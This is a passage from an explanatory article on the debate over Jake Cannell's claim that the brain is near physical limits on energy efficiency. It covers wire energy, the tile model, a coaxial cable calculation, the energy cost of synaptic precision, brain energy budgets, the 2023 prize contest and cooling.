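- Pairs of piezoelectric blocks, which change shape under a voltage, could act as converters. A small voltage squeezes one block, which presses on the other and produces a larger voltage. An IBM group worked on this and seems to have stopped.
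- Ferroelectric materials can amplify a voltage in some arrangements, and research on them continues.
- A microscopic mechanical relay could carry hundreds of electron charges on its moving arm, so a few millivolts would move it reliably. It might stick or wear out.
- Magnetic switches that respond to small currents exist, but their "on" and "off" states are still too alike.

Byrnes believes that at least some of these are physically sound, but that making billions of them in a commercial factory is a separate problem, and he was "not particularly holding [his] breath". He and Cannell therefore expect much the same from chips in the near future. They disagree about whether physics or engineering limits those chips, as Cannell and DaemonicSigil did over erasure.

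### The coaxial cable

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on the limits of CMOS, was at first inclined to believe Cannell. He found the tile model strange but suspected that any attempt to beat its numbers by a wide margin would fail, and he asked for a worked example with a real cable. Spxtr supplied one, which *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces.

The cable is a rigid coaxial type, with one conductor running inside another. Of 1 watt sent in at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts arrive after 100 metres and 906 milliwatts become heat. (The manufacturer's rating of 10.9 decibels strictly gives 81 milliwatts, which hardly affects the answer.) The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most bits a second that a noisy channel can carry:

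bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

With a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz and thermal noise of 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts, the limit is about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the lost power by the bit rate and the distance gives about 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, which is about 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure and 1/2,000 of his higher one.

No real receiver would reach that bit rate, since it would have to extract 32 bits from every cycle of bandwidth, but a system running at a tenth of the rate would still lose only about 0.5 fJ per bit. Erdil then calculated that as the power approaches zero, the loss per bit falls to about 0.2 eV for the entire 100 metres, whereas the tile model would require 100 billion eV. He called spxtr's calculation "fairly convincing" pending an answer from Cannell.

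Cannell answered that his essay was about the wires inside brains and chips and had never given a lower bound for every kind of wire. He added that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, far more than spxtr calculated. Spxtr replied that those figures include the energy used by the electronics at both ends, and that some come from data sheets that list the power only as "less than 1 watt".

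Even Cannell's own figures for cables are below his 10 fJ. The essay exempts optical links and superconductors but applies the limit to any "non-superconducting electronic wire", which includes copper cable. His better defence is that a coaxial cable is far thicker than a chip wire and needs bulky equipment at each end. DaemonicSigil agreed that the cable result does not apply to chips. A cable can carry a bit as a pulse that charges only the stretch it is passing through. A chip wire is much shorter than the wavelength of its signals, so the whole wire has to charge and discharge each time the signal changes.

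Cannell later accounted for cables by enlarging the tile, replacing the wavelength with the distance an electron travels between collisions, about 40 nanometres in copper. With tiles from 1 to 40 nanometres and bit energies from 0.1 to 1 eV, the model can produce any value from 0.4 to 160 fJ per millimetre, so a fit within that range is weak evidence for the model.

### Where the tiles came from

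Cannell took the tiles from papers by Cavin and Zhirnov, and he repeatedly asked his critics whether they thought those papers were wrong. Spxtr replied that the papers were fine but "don't say what you think they say". A commenter on Byrnes's post, who has a doctorate in experimental condensed-matter physics, went through the papers and explained how the misreading could have happened.

Cavin and Zhirnov imagine a chip at the limit of miniaturisation, with switches and wires packed as tightly as possible in tiles of equal size. Each switch has to pass its output to about four others, which takes a few tiles of wire. The electrons that carry the output spread out along this wire, and there must be enough of them that each of the four inputs has a better than even chance of receiving one. This takes about one switching energy per tile of wire. The energy is needed to make four copies of a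 bit, and the length of wire matters only because more copies need more wire. For longer wires that carry a bit from one place to another, the commenter found that Cavin and Zhirnov use the ordinary capacitance formula, as Byrnes does. The paper by Shankar and colleagues (2009), which sets out the tile model in most detail, leaves out connections between devices.

Cannell's description of the 2012 paper is compatible with this. He said it uses the tiles to calculate the energy of minimal switches together with their minimal wires. That supports assigning an energy to each switch and its immediate connections, but not to every nanometre of a million kilometres of axon.

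### Cannell's restatement

Cannell replied under Byrnes's post that part of the confusion came from his "regrettable use of fundamental" in the original essay. He now described a trade-off between size, speed and energy. Larger signals, such as electromagnetic waves, use less energy per nanometre but take up more room. Carbon nanotubes, in which electrons travel much further between collisions, might reach 10⁻²² joules per bit per nanometre, a thousandth of his original figure, but he expected them to be much slower than copper.

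His evidence is that evolution and engineering arrived at similar values with quite different materials. He said the thinnest axons use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, and myelinated ones use 5 × 10⁻²¹, close to the figure for copper wires and cables. He called the myelinated axons "a few OOM" (orders of magnitude) better, but these figures differ by a factor of 20. He also gave the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo through the cell and uses about one molecule of fuel every few nanometres.

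The capacitance account explains why axons and chip wires use similar amounts of energy without assuming a common limit. A cell membrane stores about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, so an axon 0.2 micrometres thick has about 40 times the capacitance of a chip wire of the same length. Its spikes are about a tenth of a volt, which cuts the energy a hundredfold compared with 1 volt. These differences largely cancel, so charging the axon takes about 30 fJ per millimetre. The account also explains why myelinated axons use less energy, since thicker insulation lowers capacitance, whereas insulation makes no difference in the tile model.

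A trade-off between size and energy could still leave the brain close to the best wiring for its volume. One commenter under *Brain Efficiency* tested this by imagining the salt water inside a myelinated axon replaced with copper, which conducts about 100 million times better. The core could then be far thinner and the insulation thicker within the same outer width, and the commenter calculated a 12.5-fold energy saving. That calculation would shrink a core 1 micrometre wide to a wire about one atom thick. A more realistic 10-nanometre wire would still have about an eighth of the axon's capacitance. Cannell answered that a change of material was irrelevant because the brain was already near the Landauer limit per nanometre, an argument that again assumes the tile model. An eightfold saving fits his claim that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit, but it doesn't account for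 lower voltages or for packing thinner wires closer together.

### The prize

In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a prize in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He wrote that the essay had impressed him ever since it came out and that he was puzzled by how little discussion it had received. Because he could not judge the physics himself, he promised to reward entries that engaged seriously with the technical claims and advanced the debate, whether or not they were right, and to ignore arguments about AI takeoff. Cannell offered to match the prize money.

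In July, after more than a hundred comments, Gietelink Oldenziel named Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes as the four winners. Each received $150 from Gietelink Oldenziel, Cannell and Eli Tyre. All four had challenged or questioned Cannell's physics, but under the rules the awards did not count as a ruling against him.

Gietelink Oldenziel gave his own opinion separately. He had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, but had not realised how far they departed from established physics. He now thought the tile model "seems likely invalid" and said that its claims needed to be spelled out in much more detail and peer reviewed. He still considered much of what Cannell had written about the design trade-offs of brains and computers sensible and important.

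## The energy of a synaptic operation and the total for the brain

The other half of Cannell's minimum is for synapses, the junctions where signals pass from one neuron to the next. His estimate for them depends on what a synapse does and how precisely it must do it.

### A synapse as a multiply-add

An artificial neural network repeatedly multiplies an input by a stored weight and adds the result to a running sum. Cannell treats a synapse as doing the same operation. An arriving spike makes the synapse release neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the receiving cell and lets ions flow in. A stronger synapse lets in more ions, so its strength acts as the weight, and the receiving cell adds up the currents from all its synapses. A spike is all-or-nothing, but Cannell argues that the timing of several spikes can express a finer value. He notes that at some synapses, two spikes in a row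 produce three times the response of a single spike, and three spikes produce nine times the response.

*Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds. If each activation counts as one to ten operations, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second.

A synapse also stores its weight where it uses it, whereas a GPU has to fetch weights from separate memory chips. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculated that moving an 8-bit weight one centimetre takes about 10⁻¹¹ joules. Doing that 10¹⁴ times a second would use about a kilowatt, a hundred times the brain's power, even without counting the multiplications. This is one of his better arguments, because engineers have measured similar wire energies in real chips and it doesn't depend on the tile model. GPUs avoid much of this energy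 use by applying each weight to many inputs at once, but that only helps when there are many inputs to process.

### How precision sets the energy

An analog device represents a number by an amount of something, such as electric charge. Charge comes in separate carriers, and random errors in their number blur the value. Cannell measures precision as the information in the count minus the entropy of the noise. Reconstructed from his description, the formula is

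b = log₂ N − ½ log₂[2πe N α(1 − α)]

where b is the precision in bits, N is the number of carriers and α is the chance that any one of them goes astray. He sets α to 0.06, roughly the error rate at the brain's 70 millivolts, and remarks that this value simplifies the mathematics. It does: 2πeα(1 − α) comes to 0.96, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. That leaves

N = 2²ᵇ

Each extra bit of precision therefore takes four times as many carriers. The same rule follows from the statistics of random counts. A count of N typically fluctuates by about √N, so a device can distinguish only about √N levels.

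For 8 bits, the rule gives 65,536 carriers, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. The table uses the unrounded numbers and his 0.1 eV per carrier.

| Precision | Carriers | Energy per operation | Power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 6,600 eV (10⁻¹⁵ joules) | 0.1 to 1 watt |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 100 eV | 1.6 to 16 milliwatts |
| 4 bits | 256 | 26 eV | 0.4 to 4 milliwatts |

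The result also depends heavily on α. A carrier with 0.18 eV goes the wrong way once in a thousand times, and by the same reasoning about 900 such carriers would give 8 bits for 160 eV, a fortieth of Cannell's figure. He dismisses perfectly reliable carriers as unrealistic, but 0.18 eV is far below the 1 eV he allows for a reliable bit. The random-count rule is a better defence of his figure. If carriers cross a device at random moments, their number fluctuates however high the barrier is, and a device that controlled each carrier separately would be nearly digital.

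Cannell compares his minimum with analog research chips. The best he cites reach about 10¹⁵ operations per joule (a figure reconstructed from the title of one of the papers), which corresponds to his minimum energy for an 8-bit operation. But he notes that they operate at less than 4-bit precision, where his formula gives a minimum at least 250 times lower. The match therefore doesn't show that these chips are near the limit.

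### Whether a synapse needs 8 bits

Cannell gives three reasons for choosing 8 bits. Artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well. Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured an average precision of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. And at around 8 bits, a digital multiplier starts to use less energy than an analog one.

The third reason holds up under a rough check. A textbook 8-bit digital multiplier has about 2,000 transistors. If each uses 1 eV, plus the 10 eV Cannell allows for its wires, the multiplier would use about 22,000 eV per multiplication, and analog and digital multipliers would use the same energy at about 9 bits. However, this shows only where analog computing stops being worthwhile, and the brain could be working well below that point.

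At the measured average of 5 bits, the energy falls 64-fold. Cannell replies that synapses vary widely and that the most precise ones dominate the mean energy, because energy rises steeply with precision. If a tenth of synapses had 8 bits and the rest had 5, the mean would be about 7,500 carriers, or about a ninth of his figure. His reply holds if 8-bit synapses are fairly common, but he gives no measurement of how common they are.

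A larger difficulty is that the measurements are of synapse size. In the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski described the discovery as a hidden precision in the size and shape of synapses. But a synapse can have a precise size and still transmit unreliably. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) assumes that half of all spikes arriving at a cortical synapse release no neurotransmitter. By the square-root rule, averaging out that much randomness to 8-bit precision would take about 65,000 spikes, or 36 hours at one spike every two seconds.

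Cannell drew a similar distinction in the prize thread. He wrote that a stored weight needs about 8 bits because it has to accumulate many small, noisy corrections, but that 4 bits or slightly fewer are enough when the network uses the weight. On that account, the multiplication at each spike needs a few hundred carriers, and only learning, which is slower, needs 8-bit precision.

### Pumped ions and digital multipliers

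This bears on Yudkowsky's complaint about the thousands of molecules and ions involved in each spike. Cannell answered that a synapse does more than pass on a bit. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain the "10,000-fold redundancy". He could not see why multiplying two numbers to about two decimal places should fundamentally take 100,000 times the energy of erasing a bit.

Cannell explains the redundancy with the square-root rule, which is a good explanation for an analog device that actually has 8-bit precision. At 4 bits, the rule accounts for only 256 carriers and leaves most of the redundancy unexplained.

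Cannell also points out that his 100,000 carriers match the number of ions that cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission. By Lennie's figures, pumping the ions back after one successful transmission takes about 137,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. Each molecule pumps out three sodium ions, so about 400,000 ions must have come in, four times Cannell's number. That is reasonable agreement for an estimate of this kind, but it does not show that the synapse needs that many ions. A synapse could let in enough ions for 8-bit precision and still lose that precision to failed releases.

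Some evidence suggests that the number of ions is not arbitrary. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapse that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus. Larger currents there would carry more information, but the natural currents carry the most information per unit of energy. This supports Cannell's view that evolution is a good engineer. But the result is about the best current for a synapse made of ion channels and pumps, and a different device might need far fewer charge carriers.

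DaemonicSigil objected that physics does not require multiplication to be analog. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication below 0.32 eV, the energy needed to erase the sixteen input bits at 0.02 eV each. That is about 20,000 times less than the analog figure. If the brain's randomness is useful, a machine could take random bits from its surroundings and gain a little energy by doing so.

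Cannell called this "nonsense" because it left out the energy needed for a reliable bit and the many transistors and wires inside a multiplier. He is right about conventional circuits, judging by the 22,000 eV figure above. The 0.32 eV figure applies to a circuit that computes reversibly, recovers its signal energy and erases only the inputs. This disagreement therefore depends on the earlier one about whether a computer has to discard its signals.

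Another participant in the prize thread doubted that counting multiply-adds measures what the brain achieves. Simulating the particles in a box of gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the gas is not performing those operations. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* made the same distinction about a report by Joe Carlsmith that Cannell cites. Carlsmith estimates how much computing power it would take to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to match its performance, not how much computation the brain does.

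Cannell replied that the same complaint applies to a student's first neural network. The network may waste most of a GPU's operations, but engineers still rate the GPU by how many it can perform. This is a fair way to compare hardware, but it makes his result a minimum only for a machine that repeats the brain's operations one by one. A machine that reached the same answers with fewer operations could use less energy.

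### What the brain actually spends

Cannell puts the brain's power consumption at 10 watts, while the usual figure is 20. Both are reasonable, because the brain takes in about 20 watts of chemical energy as glucose, based on the 77 milligrams a minute that Lennie cites, and cells capture roughly half of that energy in ATP.

Lennie took a detailed energy budget for rat neurons, by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin (2001), and scaled it up to the larger neurons of the human cortex. One spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules:

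- 52% goes on pumping back the ions that enter at the receiving synapses.
- 33% goes on sending the spike along the axon, and about 6% on carrying it through the dendrites and cell body.
- 9% goes on releasing and recycling neurotransmitter.

Lennie divided the energy available for spikes by the energy each one uses, and found that the average cortical neuron can sustain only 0.16 spikes a second. Extreme assumptions raise this to 0.94, so Cannell's rate of 0.5 is within the range.

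At about 0.5 eV per ATP molecule, one successful synaptic transmission uses about 80,000 eV, including the energy spent on the neurotransmitter. That is 12 times Cannell's minimum for 8 bits and about 800 times his minimum for 5 bits. It is also 4.4 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, or about 560,000 times the limit for erasing eight bits. The last figure happens to be close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million.

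*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the cortex's total energy use by its number of synapses. For primates, this gives 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. At one operation every two seconds, that is 160,000 to 280,000 eV per operation, or 2 to 3.5 times the energy of a transmission alone.

The difference arises because most of the brain's energy is not used for spikes. By Lennie's estimate, spikes account for about 13% of the cortex's energy use. Another 38% maintains the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells, and most of the rest goes to functions unrelated to signalling. More recent evidence also points to high baseline energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) describes a review by Jamadar and colleagues (2025), which found that a brain working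 on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one.

By Lennie's figures, spikes in the cortex use about 0.6 watts. The cortex accounts for 44% of the brain's energy use, so if the other regions spend a similar share of their energy on spikes, spikes in the whole brain use about 1.4 watts. That is less than the 2 watts at the top of Cannell's range for the minimum. No device can use less energy than the minimum for its work, so unless Lennie's estimate is too low, Cannell's upper figure is based on too much work or too much energy for each step.

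Levy and Calvert divided the cortex's energy differently, separating computation within neurons from communication between them. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of their 2021 paper, assigns 0.1 watts to computation and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. The computation figure is at the bottom of Cannell's range for synapses, which is 0.1 to 1 watt, and the communication figure is 3.5 times his 1-watt minimum for reliable wires. Wolpert had similarly expected the axons to be far from the physical limits.

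Levy and Calvert nevertheless concluded that neurons compute about 10⁸ times less efficiently than the physical ideal (the exponent is reconstructed). Their result differs so much from Cannell's partly because he counts every synaptic operation, whereas they count the information a neuron produces after combining thousands of inputs. At 0.1 watts, a gap of 10⁸ implies about 3 × 10¹¹ bits a second for the whole cortex. Cannell's lower figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, at 8 bits each, comes to 8 × 10¹⁴ bits a second, more than 2,000 times as many.

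### The whole-brain sum

Cannell adds the minimum power for wires to the minimum for synapses and compares the sum with 10 watts. The table below repeats the calculation with 5-bit synapses, and then with wire energy calculated from the ordinary capacitance formula at 0.1 to 0.5 volts.

| Assumptions | Wires | Synapses | Total | 10 watts divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell's | 0.1 to 1 W | 0.1 to 1 W | 0.2 to 2 W | 5 to 50 |
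| 5-bit synapses | 0.1 to 1 W | 0.002 to 0.016 W | 0.1 to 1 W | 10 to 100 |
| 5-bit synapses, capacitance formula for wires | 0.0075 to 0.19 W | 0.002 to 0.016 W | 0.009 to 0.21 W | 50 to 1,100 |

The last row still describes an irreversible machine that discards its signal energy, but it leaves out the difficulty of building switches that work well at such low voltages. The gap in that row is about two to three orders of magnitude, compared with Cannell's estimate of about one and Yudkowsky's of six. Counting only the 1.4 watts that spikes use would divide every ratio by about seven, but it would understate the energy the brain needs, because a neuron must maintain its resting voltage to be able to fire.

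### "Given its size"

Cannell's conclusion assumes a brain of fixed size. He estimates that the brain's radius is probably 10 times larger than its parts require, and at most 100 times. Shrinking the radius tenfold would cut his minimum for wires to 0.01–0.1 watts but leave the minimum for synapses unchanged, so the total would fall only from 0.2–2 watts to 0.11–1.1 watts. If synapses had 5 bits of precision, which is less than he assumes, the same shrinkage would reduce the total about ninefold.

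Cannell uses too small a surface area for the brain in his argument about heat. With that area, his formula gives an uncooled brain a temperature of about 91 °C, which he calls "sufficient to boil the blood". With the surface area of a sphere that holds the brain's 1,000 cubic centimetres, the same formula gives −27 °C.

Cannell explained in the prize thread that he used radiation only to show how hot a device would get without active cooling. Blood flow easily provides active cooling for the brain. About three-quarters of a litre passes through each minute, and 20 watts warms it by only about 0.4 °C. Engineered cooling can remove far more heat. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of water flowing at 100 metres a second through branching pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, which would carry away 400 megawatts if heated from 0 to 100 °C.

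Cannell argues more generally that shrinking a device concentrates its heat over less surface. If the radius falls tenfold, the heat passing through each square centimetre rises a hundredfold for synapses and tenfold for wires. But blood vessels throughout the brain collect heat close to where cells produce it, so the heat doesn't all have to leave through the outer surface. A smaller brain would have less room for vessels, so cooling still limits its size, though much less strictly than Cannell's calculation suggests.

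One participant in the prize thread defended a modest version of the claim, that the brain is as large as it is because cooling takes a lot of an animal's resources, rather than because evolution missed an easy improvement. The commenter who had calculated cooling by contact tentatively accepted this but replied that engineered hardware does not face the same constraint. Cannell said that how temperature scales with size was not one of his core claims, and that correcting it would probably not change his conclusion much.
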